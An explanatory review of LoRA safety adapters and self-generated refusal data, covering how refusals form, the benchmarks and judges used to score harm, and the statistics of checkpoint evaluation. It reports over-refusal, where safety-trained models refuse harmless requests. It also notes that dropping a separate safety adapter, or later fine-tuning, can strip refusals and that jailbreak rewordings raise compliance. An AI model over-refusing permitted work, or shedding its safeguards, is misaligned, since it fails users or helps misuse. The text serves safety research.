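# LoRA safety fine-tuning and self-generated alignment data: do a language model's refusals last?

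## Refusals, adapters and self-generated data

A refusal is an answer in which a language model declines a request, usually because complying would help someone do harm. Most models learn to refuse during safety fine-tuning, a separate round of training that follows the much longer one in which they learn language. In this round, developers can update every weight in the model, or they can freeze the weights and train a small add-on, such as the widely used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Developers also need examples of good refusals, and one cheap source is the model itself, which can write the answers it is then trained on.

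It matters in practice whether refusals learned this way last, because people who download an open model often train it further, for example on medical questions or mathematics. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such training weakened a model's safety even though the new data contained nothing harmful.

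### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A language model handles text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its weights, typically billions of numbers arranged in matrices, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. A model with only this training is a base model. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation, which could be an answer or more questions, as on an exam sheet. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and good answers to them, so it answers the question. A reasoning model has been trained to write out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before the final answer. The starting model for a round of fine-tuning is the model, of any kind, as it was before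 that round.

The sequence is easy to follow in the Olmo 3 family because its developers published every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finished with long documents. From that base they trained an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a Think model, which reasons first. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning.

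In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-weight versions on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, with another language model as judge. The base model's final answers were unsafe 39.0% of the time, the Instruct model's 3.9% and the Think model's 7.6%. The gap between Instruct and Think doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two branches had different training data and objectives. Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because their thinking mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-weight model. In the 8-billion-weight model, the rate rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%, a difference just short of statistical significance.

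Base models refuse some harmful requests, but not reliably, because they are pretrained to produce likely continuations of text, and a refusal is only one plausible continuation of a harmful request. In *base llms refuse too*, a LessWrong post, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and counted answers that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the time on average, against 90% for their chat versions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore overstated the point in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* when they wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests at all.

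Pretraining data probably explain part of this. Web text collected since ChatGPT's release contains its refusals, and some developers filter out unsafe text or mix in instructions with answers, as Ettinger and colleagues deliberately did in the middle stage of training Olmo 3. But LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, often with a blunt statement that it did not understand or was unable to comply. The wording around the request also matters. A commenter on the post reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format and 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant.

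Recent base models vary widely in how often they refuse. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports refusal rates on direct harmful requests of 97.5% for a Qwen base model, 47.5% for a LLaMA one and 29.5% for a Ministral one. Instruction tuning does not guarantee refusals either. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with roughly 70% of the harmful requests. Whether a model is labelled "base" or "instruct" is therefore a poor guide to how often it refuses, and researchers have to measure that rate before any further training.

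### Supervised fine-tuning, one token at a time

In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, developers show the model a request x together with a target answer y and adjust the weights so that the answer becomes more probable. The model never has to produce the whole answer at once. Training takes the target's tokens in order and, at each position, raises the probability of the correct token given the request and the correct tokens before it. For one example the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

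L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights under training and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Training averages this loss over the dataset. When the requests are harmful and the targets are refusals or other safe answers, the procedure is refusal SFT. Developers usually save a copy of the weights at intervals, for instance after every epoch (one pass through the data), and each saved copy is a checkpoint.

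Suppose the training target is "I can't help with that" and the starting model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, "can't" a probability of 0.10 after it, and each later token 0.8. With natural logarithms, the first token contributes 3.00 to the loss, the second 2.30 and each of the others 0.22. Training therefore acts mostly on the first two tokens, because the model is already likely to finish the sentence once it has produced "I can't".

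Real models behave much like this. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama-2-7B answered harmfully 68.6% of the time and Gemma-7B 85.4%, against 0% and 2.1% for their safety-trained versions. When the researchers made each base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and then continue freely, the harmful share fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma, without any further training. They also compared the token probabilities of base and safety-trained models across harmful answers, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens.

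So a model can come to look safe when little has changed except how its responses begin. The training loss helps to explain this, because it is computed for each token with the earlier tokens of the target response already in place. Qi and colleagues observe that people do not naturally write demonstrations that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Ordinary refusal SFT therefore gives the model no examples of what to do after a compliant beginning.

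### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the corrected matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and it is much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the scale of the correction. Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as the starting model does. Training then applies the same loss as before but adjusts only A and B.

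The rank limits the changes the adapter can make. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. The adapter uses the row to reduce the incoming vector to one number, which measures how far the vector points in one direction. It then adds the column to the output in proportion to that number. At rank 8, there are eight such row-and-column pairs.

The saving is large. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning trains them all. An adapter trains r × (d + k) numbers, a count that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives:

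| Method | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 | 0.39% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 1 × (4096 + 4096) = 8,192 | 0.05% |

The adapter has only 0.05% as many parameters as W, but it can alter every entry of W because the product BA is itself a 4096 by 4096 matrix. Its low rank limits the variety of possible changes. Their size depends on α and on the values in A and B, and even a rank-1 adapter can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

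A safety adapter is a LoRA adapter trained on safety data, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. A task adapter is one trained on something else, such as mathematics or medical questions. In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) give a reason to expect that a safety adapter can work at very low rank. Earlier research, including work by Arditi and colleagues, had traced refusal to one or a few directions in a model's internal activity, and a low-rank correction acts along only a few directions. Full fine-tuning can change the weights in many other directions, which may interfere with abilities unrelated to refusing.

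Developers can merge a trained adapter into the model by computing W′ once and storing it in place of W. The merged model runs at the same speed as the original, and anyone who has kept A and B can recover W by subtraction. Alternatively, developers can keep the adapter in a separate file and have the model add its contribution each time it runs. This slows the model somewhat, but lets one copy serve many purposes. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes as one model plus a hundred adapters, compared with about 35 terabytes as full copies.

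Anyone running a model with a separate safety adapter can leave the adapter out, which removes the refusals it supplied. Merging the adapter into the model's weights prevents this, and the merged model becomes the starting model for any later training. Suppose a hospital then trains a task adapter on it. The safety correction stays unchanged in the frozen weights, and the hospital could recover the safer model by removing the task adapter. But while the task adapter is in use, the model runs on the sum of the two corrections, and the task correction may push the opening tokens of its answers back towards compliance.

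### Training data that the model writes itself

Refusal SFT needs target answers. In self-generated data, the model being trained, or a frozen copy of it, writes the training examples. A model can learn from its own refusals because it often behaves better with an extra instruction in its prompt than without one.

Suppose a model will write a text message telling someone's grandmother that her bank account is frozen and that she must reply with her PIN. A developer repeats the request, but first instructs the model to consider whether it could hurt someone and, if so, to decline, give the reason and offer lawful help. The model now declines, explaining that the message is meant to trick her out of her PIN, and offers to help draft a letter to her bank instead. The developer runs this reply through a filter, such as a guard model (a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe). If the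 reply passes, the developer stores it with the original request, without the instruction. The developer then trains the model on this pair, which makes it more likely to refuse the request even without the instruction.

The model samples an answer y with both the instruction s and the request x in view, and training then raises the probability of y given x alone. The main advantage is that the answer is already in the model's natural wording, so training is, in principle, less likely to change its style along with its refusals. However, if the model misses the harm even with the instruction present, it writes a bad example, and only the filter can keep that example out of the training set.

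*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a closely related method. The researchers had an instruction-tuned model answer harmful requests under an added instruction to analyse how and why each request was harmful, then trained a base model on the answers. They removed empty or malformed answers and audited samples from each category of harm rather than assuming that the answers were safe. The data were not strictly self-generated, because one model wrote the answers and another was trained on them, though the two may come from the same family, as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct do.

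There is evidence that safer behaviour can persist without written guidance. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) trained reasoning models to internalise safety guidelines and tested them without those guidelines in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning raised the overall score on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, by 0.141 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.133 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

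### What "keeping refusals intact" means

The phrase runs together three questions, and each needs its own measurement.

Testing whether a safety adapter creates refusals requires scoring the starting model and the adapted model on the same harmful requests. If the starting model already refuses 97.5% of them, the adapter can raise the refusal rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

A model that refused every request would do perfectly on harmful ones but be useless. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, more SFT examples made the models safer, but eventually also made them refuse more harmless requests (over-refusal). An adapter may also make the model worse at mathematics or at writing coherent prose.

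To test whether refusals survive later training, the experimenter has to train the model again on something else and rescore it. The result depends on when the model is scored. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on harmless tasks with LoRA and tested a checkpoint after every epoch. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first epoch or two and then less common again, so a single early checkpoint would have made the models look less safe than the last one did.

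Evidence on one of these questions does not settle another. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of harmless fine-tuning, reports safety measurements and explicitly does not claim that usefulness was preserved beyond what its tests covered. Confusing the questions can also distort the measurements. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, some checkpoints answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, labelled many of those letters unsafe, so the model's lost ability to answer in sentences was scored as a loss of safety.

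An adapter with few side effects may even produce less durable refusals. A small change to the model is less likely to damage its mathematical ability, but it might also be easier for later training to undo. Testing this requires a second round of training.

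## Scoring each checkpoint for harm

A researcher scores the model before training and at each saved checkpoint to learn whether training has created or eroded refusals. The scores are comparable only if everything except the weights stays the same.

### The procedure

Before training, the researcher picks harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and a test of ability such as mathematics problems, and keeps them all out of the training data. The starting model answers every prompt first. During training, the researcher saves checkpoints at regular intervals, gives each one the same prompts, and scores the answers by the same rules.

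Decoding, the way the model chooses each token from its probabilities, also has to stay the same. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature determines how often it draws unlikely ones (a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding). The maximum length of an answer matters too. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing it could shift the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 30% under the phrase-matching rules of earlier studies, and fixed the limit at 512 tokens.

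The main score is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful prompts on which the model fails to behave safely. For harmful prompts x₁ to x_N and the model's answers y₁ to y_N,

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where c is 1 if the scoring rule counts the answer as a failure and 0 if it does not. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, but the formula works equally well for plain requests. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Ability has its own score, such as the share of mathematics problems solved.

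Suppose a starting model has an ASR of 30%, refuses 4% of harmless prompts and solves 60% of the problems. After one epoch the figures are 8%, 6% and 59%, and after two they are 3%, 35% and 58%. The second checkpoint is better by ASR alone, but it refuses about a third of harmless prompts.

Some studies don't measure over-refusal, which is easy to leave out by accident. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, to answer more safely, then tested it on 32 harmless requests. Their scoring rule counted refusals as safe, so they acknowledge that the 0% unsafe rate could not show whether the model over-refused. They had also used 15 of the 32 requests in training.

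### What the benchmarks contain

AdvBench is an early and popular set of 520 harmful requests written by a language model. Souly, Lu and colleagues point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that 24 of them ask how to make a bomb. Learning to refuse only those would lower a model's ASR by up to 4.6 points. Other prompts are muddled, such as one that treats eco-terrorism as an attack on the environment.

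Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to avoid such prompts. Its 313 requests fall into six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods, with at least 50 in each. The researchers kept only requests that current models from the major providers refused and that a person with internet access could write a good answer to within an hour. The second condition lets a scorer check whether an answer is good.

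HarmBench is broader, with 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 110 involve images, so studies of text models use at most 400. Those 400 include 200 direct requests and 100 requests that come with a passage of context, such as a voter's profile followed by a request for a personalised email spreading a false claim about ballot stuffing. The other 100 ask for copyrighted text, and Mazeika and colleagues check directly whether the model reproduced it. A small model that never memorised a song's lyrics can therefore pass such an item without refusing, and these items make up a quarter of the text score.

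The current release of SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories of harm. The categories fall under hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine or law. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) describes the original version, which had one more category and also supplied 9,000 rewordings of its requests. Most studies skip the rewordings, although they can greatly change the results. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct complied with 13.1% of the plain requests and with 91.5% of the same requests when they were reworded in the most effective of twenty styles.

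XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, that use words also found in dangerous requests (*XSTest*, 2023). One type asks about killing something that is not a person, such as a computer process or, in an example from *aiXamine* (2025), weeds in a garden. A model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so XSTest also has 200 unsafe counterparts with minimal changes of wording ("kill a person"). *XSTest* intends the counterparts as a check on the safe questions and warns that they are not a full test of safety, but some studies use them as one.

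WildJailbreak contains harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, both written plainly and in the disguises people use for jailbreaks, so a researcher can measure ASR and over-refusal rate on prompts of similar style.

A benchmark's difficulty limits how much improvement it can detect. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed results from HELM Safety, a public evaluation of many models, and counted an answer as a pass only if every judge gave it a perfect score. The pass rate was 0.67 on HarmBench and between 0.92 and 0.94 on the easier refusal sets. A model near the average can gain only six to eight percentage points on the easier sets, so a safety adapter that worked would score much like one that did nothing.

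### Refusal phrases, judges and guard models

The simplest way to score an answer is to search it for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and count it as harmful if none appears. Another way is to use a judge, a language model that reads the request and the answer and applies a written standard, usually whether the answer helps with the harmful request. A guard model does a similar job but is trained to recognise a fixed list of hazards.

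Take the request from the previous section for a text message that will get someone's grandmother to send her PIN. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers: "Banks send text messages for many reasons. A good text message is short, clear and polite." Phrase matching finds no refusal and records a successful attack. A judge that looks for help with the fraud finds none and labels the answer safe. On StrongREJECT's scale the answer gets zero. That scale runs from 0 to 1:

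score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

In the formula, "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. The invented answer is not a refusal, but it gets the lowest rating for both.

A judge can correctly score a response as harmless even when the model has not refused, so a low attack success rate (ASR) does not by itself show that a safety adapter has taught refusals. Researchers interested in refusals have to count them separately.

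Phrase matching can also count a harmful reply as a refusal, when a model apologises and then writes the scam message anyway. Mazeika and colleagues included this case among the tests a scoring method should pass before anyone relies on it, and found that many previously used methods failed at least some of them.

Souly and colleagues compared scoring methods with human ratings. Five people rated each answer from four models under 17 jailbreaks, and the researchers took the median rating for 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.484 on average. A GPT-4 judge from earlier work overstated it by 0.208, while HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT judge were both within about 0.013 of the human average. Phrase matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.394. Jailbreaks often produce vague or broken answers,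 so phrase matching is probably more accurate on plain requests to an undamaged model. But fine-tuning can also damage a model's answers, and phrase matching then overstates harm for the same reason.

Good judges still disagree with each other. In a supplementary check, Latif and colleagues had three judges score checkpoints of Olmo 3, including the base model and two versions that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning:

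| Checkpoint | Unsafe, Claude Haiku | Unsafe, GPT | Unsafe, Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning, general tasks | 67% | 31% | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 46% | 41% | 20% |

Each judge ranks a different checkpoint last. This may be unusual, since Latif and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between the judges' orderings of the checkpoints. Disagreement about the rate of unsafe answers is common, however. Of the 246 disputed answers they examined, Haiku alone had labeled 134 unsafe, often because the answer discussed a harmful subject at length or was short and ambiguous. Two models may therefore be equally safe even if one paper reports a rate of 20% and another reports 40%.

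### Two studies that tested the measurement

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at the National Research Council Canada examined how much these choices affect studies of fine-tuning. They measured how much the harm score moves when nothing of interest has changed. They trained LoRA adapters on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, using 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from each of two general datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. This gave 100 checkpoints, and training Llama on answers it had written itself gave another 50. They tested the checkpoints on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests and scored the answers with the benchmark's own judge, a Mistral model that the benchmark's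 makers had trained on 2,640 human-labelled answers.

In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. The researchers sampled these answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap reflects randomness in both training and sampling. Sampling alone could change the verdict on a single prompt. When asked for abuse of Asian students, one checkpoint responded with a rebuke in one run and wrote the abuse in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama checkpoints more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

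Still, every open model trained on the human-written answers became substantially more harmful than its starting model, whatever the seed. Noise of this size does not hide a large loss of safety, but it can easily hide or imitate the few points that separate one protective method from another. When Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions, its harm scores stayed much lower, by a margin well outside the noise. This suggests that the content of the training answers, rather than the mechanics of LoRA training, was the main cause of the damage.

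Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same group, varied the measurement. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings and five epochs per run, which produced 400 checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered 1,840 harmful prompts: the 440 from SORRY-Bench, the 200 unsafe ones from XSTest, and 1,200 from BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful questions. Llama Guard 3 scored the answers, and for some checkpoints the SORRY-Bench judge did as well. The researchers also measured perplexity as a rough sign of incoherence. Perplexity rises as a text becomes less predictable to another language model, in this case the older GPT-2.

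Training on multiple-choice science questions produced the single-letter answers described earlier, which inflated the harm scores. The Qwen 8B checkpoint with the best science accuracy had a harm rate of 35.8%, compared with 6.8% for the starting model. The 4B model's rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. When the 4B model was trained instead on mathematics problems with written-out solutions, its rate fell to 8.5%.

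Broken output can also make a model look safer than it is. When Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B on 1,200 hazardous prompts, it reached a final answer on only 63.8%, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. If they had counted the missing answers as safe, the unsafe rate would have been 11.7%. A harm score should therefore be reported with a count of empty answers and some measure of coherence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity.

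The two judges' results differed even when the answers were coherent. On models trained on Alpaca, the SORRY-Bench judge usually labeled more answers compliant than Llama Guard labeled harmful. This would be expected if models often gave safe answers instead of refusing, such as general legal information in response to a request in the "unqualified advice" category. For the 1-billion-weight Llama, compliance rose over the five epochs while harmfulness fell, so whether its safety improved depends on which measure a developer cares about.

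The choice of prompts also affected the results. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B ended well below its starting harm rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on 500 BeaverTails prompts that GPT-4o had classed as clearly harmful in intent. The training, weights and judge were the same in both comparisons. Most of these studies were designed to measure whether safety rose or fell, and here the answer depended on the prompt set, so a result on a single benchmark deserves less confidence than its reported precision suggests.

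### Uneven trajectories and sampling error

Harm scores need not move steadily in one direction during training. In an exploratory run, Latif and colleagues recorded VibeThinker-3B's unsafe rate every ten training steps:

| Training step | Unsafe rate | Change since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | – |
| 20 | 21.4% | +3.1 points |
| 30 | 19.7% | −1.7 points |
| 40 | 17.6% | −2.1 points |
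| 50 | 16.3% | −1.3 points |

Here too the verdict depends on the stopping point, because the model looks worse at step 20 than at step 10, and better at step 50. The run is weak evidence about safety adapters. It used neither LoRA nor refusal examples, and the training method was evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. It was a single run recorded for only 50 steps, whereas the main experiments lasted 300. The paper doesn't report a starting score under the same conditions or the number of prompts used for these five rates.

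Without the number of prompts, a reader cannot tell whether the bump at step 20 is real. If a model's true unsafe rate is p and the researcher tests it on n prompts drawn at random, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 5% on 310 prompts, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/310) = 0.0124, or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 2.6% to 7.4%. Latif and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works better for rates near zero and here runs from 3.1% to 8.0%. If the exploratory run used 200 prompts with one answer to each, as the paper's main test did, every rate in the table has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the rise from 18.3% to 21.4% could easily be due to chance.

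Giving every checkpoint the same prompts lets the researcher see which answers changed. Suppose one checkpoint gives 16 unsafe answers out of 310 and a later one gives 9. If seven answers improved and none got worse, the change is hard to attribute to chance, because if changes in both directions were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur only 1.6% of the time. If ten improved and three got worse, the totals would be the same, but that probability would be 9%.

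The formula accounts only for error from the choice of prompts. Latif and colleagues found that their results were not repeatable even with greedy decoding, which in principle removes the randomness of sampling. When they tested the same checkpoints twice with the same recorded settings, one trained by reinforcement learning was 3.0 points less safe than the starting model the first time and 5.5 points safer the second. Hardly any answers matched exactly between the two runs, probably because tiny rounding differences changed one token and therefore the rest of the answer. When they instead sampled eight answers per prompt, the difference from the starting model shrank to 0.2 points, with an interval from 1.9 points safer to 1.6 points less safe.

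Saving many checkpoints also creates a selection bias if a researcher reports only the one with the lowest unsafe rate. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true unsafe rate of 5%, and each is tested on 310 prompts. If the errors are independent, the lowest score will on average fall about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate by chance, at roughly 3.1%. If the starting model also has a true rate of 5%, training will appear to have cut harmful answers by more than a third when it had no effect. The bias is smaller in practice because the checkpoints are tested on the same prompts, which makes their errors partly correlated, but it always favours the trained model.

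The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another. Mazeika and colleagues split HarmBench into 100 validation behaviours and 410 test behaviours, and forbid tuning on the test behaviours. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead picked the LoRA checkpoint with the best task accuracy, as a developer probably would, so the harm score did not affect the choice. Latif and colleagues chose their checkpoint using 40 separate validation prompts, but they had already checked earlier exploratory runs on the 200 test prompts, and they say their result needs confirming on a fresh set.

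## Adapters trained on refusal examples

A base model that learns to follow instructions only from harmless examples will often follow harmful instructions too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by adding a few refusals to the training data. They used three base models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) and 20,000 general instructions with answers from Alpaca. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to these instructions and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each mixture.

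The harmful requests came from an Anthropic dataset of questions written to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo turned the questions into instructions and wrote the safe answers, most of them refusals. The researchers then reviewed the answers by hand. LLaMA was therefore trained on another model's answers, not on self-generated data.

The adapters were small. For LLaMA they had rank 4 and an α of 16, and they modified only two matrices in each attention layer (the part of the model that combines information from different tokens). Training ran for four epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Each adapter learned both to follow instructions and to refuse, so removing the refusals would also remove the instruction-following.

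Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked. Harm scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the training mixture, reduced them greatly. Adding safety examples hardly changed the model's ability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it scored 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

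Over-refusal increased, and the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. BoolQ and the other ability tests did not reveal this problem because their questions do not sound dangerous.

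The refusals also depended on how people phrased their requests. Models trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Bianchi and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether LoRA itself helped preserve the models' abilities.

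### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The safety data were about 4,000 jailbreak prompts of 15 types, with safe answers that GPT-4 had written. The researchers trained each model on these examples alone with each method, and also ran full fine-tuning on the same data mixed with 12,000 general examples.

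They repeated all three versions with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer, here the safe one, more probable relative to the other. In the mixed version, each of the 12,000 general examples paired a more helpful answer with a less helpful one.

Llama Guard 2 decided which answers were unsafe. MT-Bench measures the quality of conversations on a scale from 1 to 10, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems. The results for Qwen were:

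| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.43% | 71.2% |
| Refusal SFT, full, safety data | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.22% | 60.4% |
| Refusal SFT, full, mixed data | 16.25% | 6.80 | 68.84% | 61.4% |
| Refusal SFT, LoRA, safety data | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.47% | 70.2% |
| DPO, full, safety data | 15.95% | 7.64 | 69.98% | 66.4% |
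| DPO, full, mixed data | 29.95% | 7.66 | 70.50% | 69.2% |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.40% | 7.71 | 70.20% | 71.6% |

Full refusal SFT nearly eliminated unsafe answers but lowered the model's mathematics score by 10.8 points. With LoRA, the ASR was 7.80% and the mathematics score fell by one point, a drop that could easily be chance, since the standard error on 500 problems is about two points. Adding general data to full SFT recovered only one point in mathematics and led to many more unsafe answers. LoRA did better than full SFT on mixed data in every column of the table. The experiment did not include LoRA on mixed data, so it cannot show whether general examples would have helped LoRA as well.

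DPO preserved ability better than full refusal SFT but reduced ASR less. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training, because full DPO ran for one epoch and full SFT for three.

On Llama, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals with LoRA cut the attack success rate from 18.30% to 0.45%, while MMLU fell only from 54.48% to 53.49%. After full SFT on safety data alone, MMLU fell to 9.34%. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so forgetting facts cannot explain this score. Mou and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it began with the right option, so a refusal counted as an error. They also read some of the answers and found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by little more than two points. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge was therefore probably over-refusal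 or a failure to follow the answer format.

Part of LoRA's advantage may likewise be less over-refusal. But Mou and colleagues did not run an over-refusal benchmark, so their results don't show how often the LoRA models refused harmless requests that sounded harmful. Bianchi and colleagues' experience with 2,000 safety examples makes this the most important missing number.

Mistral lost more performance than the other two models. LoRA cut its ASR from 56.70% to 7.15%, but MMLU fell from 56.81% to 53.36% and MT-Bench from 6.55 to 6.20. Full SFT on safety data alone cut ASR to zero, but MMLU fell to 6.25%, MT-Bench to 3.08 and MATH-500 from 10.0% to 0.4%. LoRA did much less damage than full SFT in all three models, but the claim that it preserves performance fits Qwen and Llama better than Mistral.

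### Three successive rounds of safety training

Developers often discover new jailbreaks after they have trained a model, and then train it again. To imitate this, Mou and colleagues divided the 15 jailbreak types into three groups and introduced one group per round. They compared LoRA refusal SFT with full DPO, both on safety data alone. WildJailbreak ASR fell in every round:

| | Qwen, LoRA SFT | Qwen, full DPO | Llama, LoRA SFT | Llama, full DPO |
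|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.05% | 40.05% | 18.30% | 18.30% |
| Round 1 | 32.55% | 33.45% | 10.80% | 12.30% |
| Round 2 | 21.70% | 22.90% | 5.75% | 10.70% |
| Round 3 | 14.55% | 21.35% | 1.50% | 8.65% |

Llama scored 53.70% on MMLU after training with LoRA and 44.65% after full DPO. Qwen's scores were nearly the same, at 69.83% with LoRA and 69.75% with full DPO.

The comparison changes both the fine-tuning method (LoRA or full fine-tuning) and the training objective (SFT or DPO). In the single-round experiment, SFT on safety data had reduced ASR more than DPO under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the lower ASR in the later rounds could come from SFT alone. Splitting the data may also have made training less effective, since a single round of LoRA SFT on all 15 types had reduced ASR to 7.80% for Qwen and 0.45% for Llama.

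Every round consisted of more safety training, so the experiment shows that safety gains can accumulate, but not whether refusals survive training on something else. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, on six tasks in succession, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks declined much faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. This gives some reason for concern that training a task adapter after a safety adapter could weaken refusals, but the evidence is indirect because none of the six tasks was refusal and RoBERTa does not write answers.

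### The orthogonality account

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA has small side effects because its safety correction responds to directions in the model's internal activity that the original weights hardly use.

The argument relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

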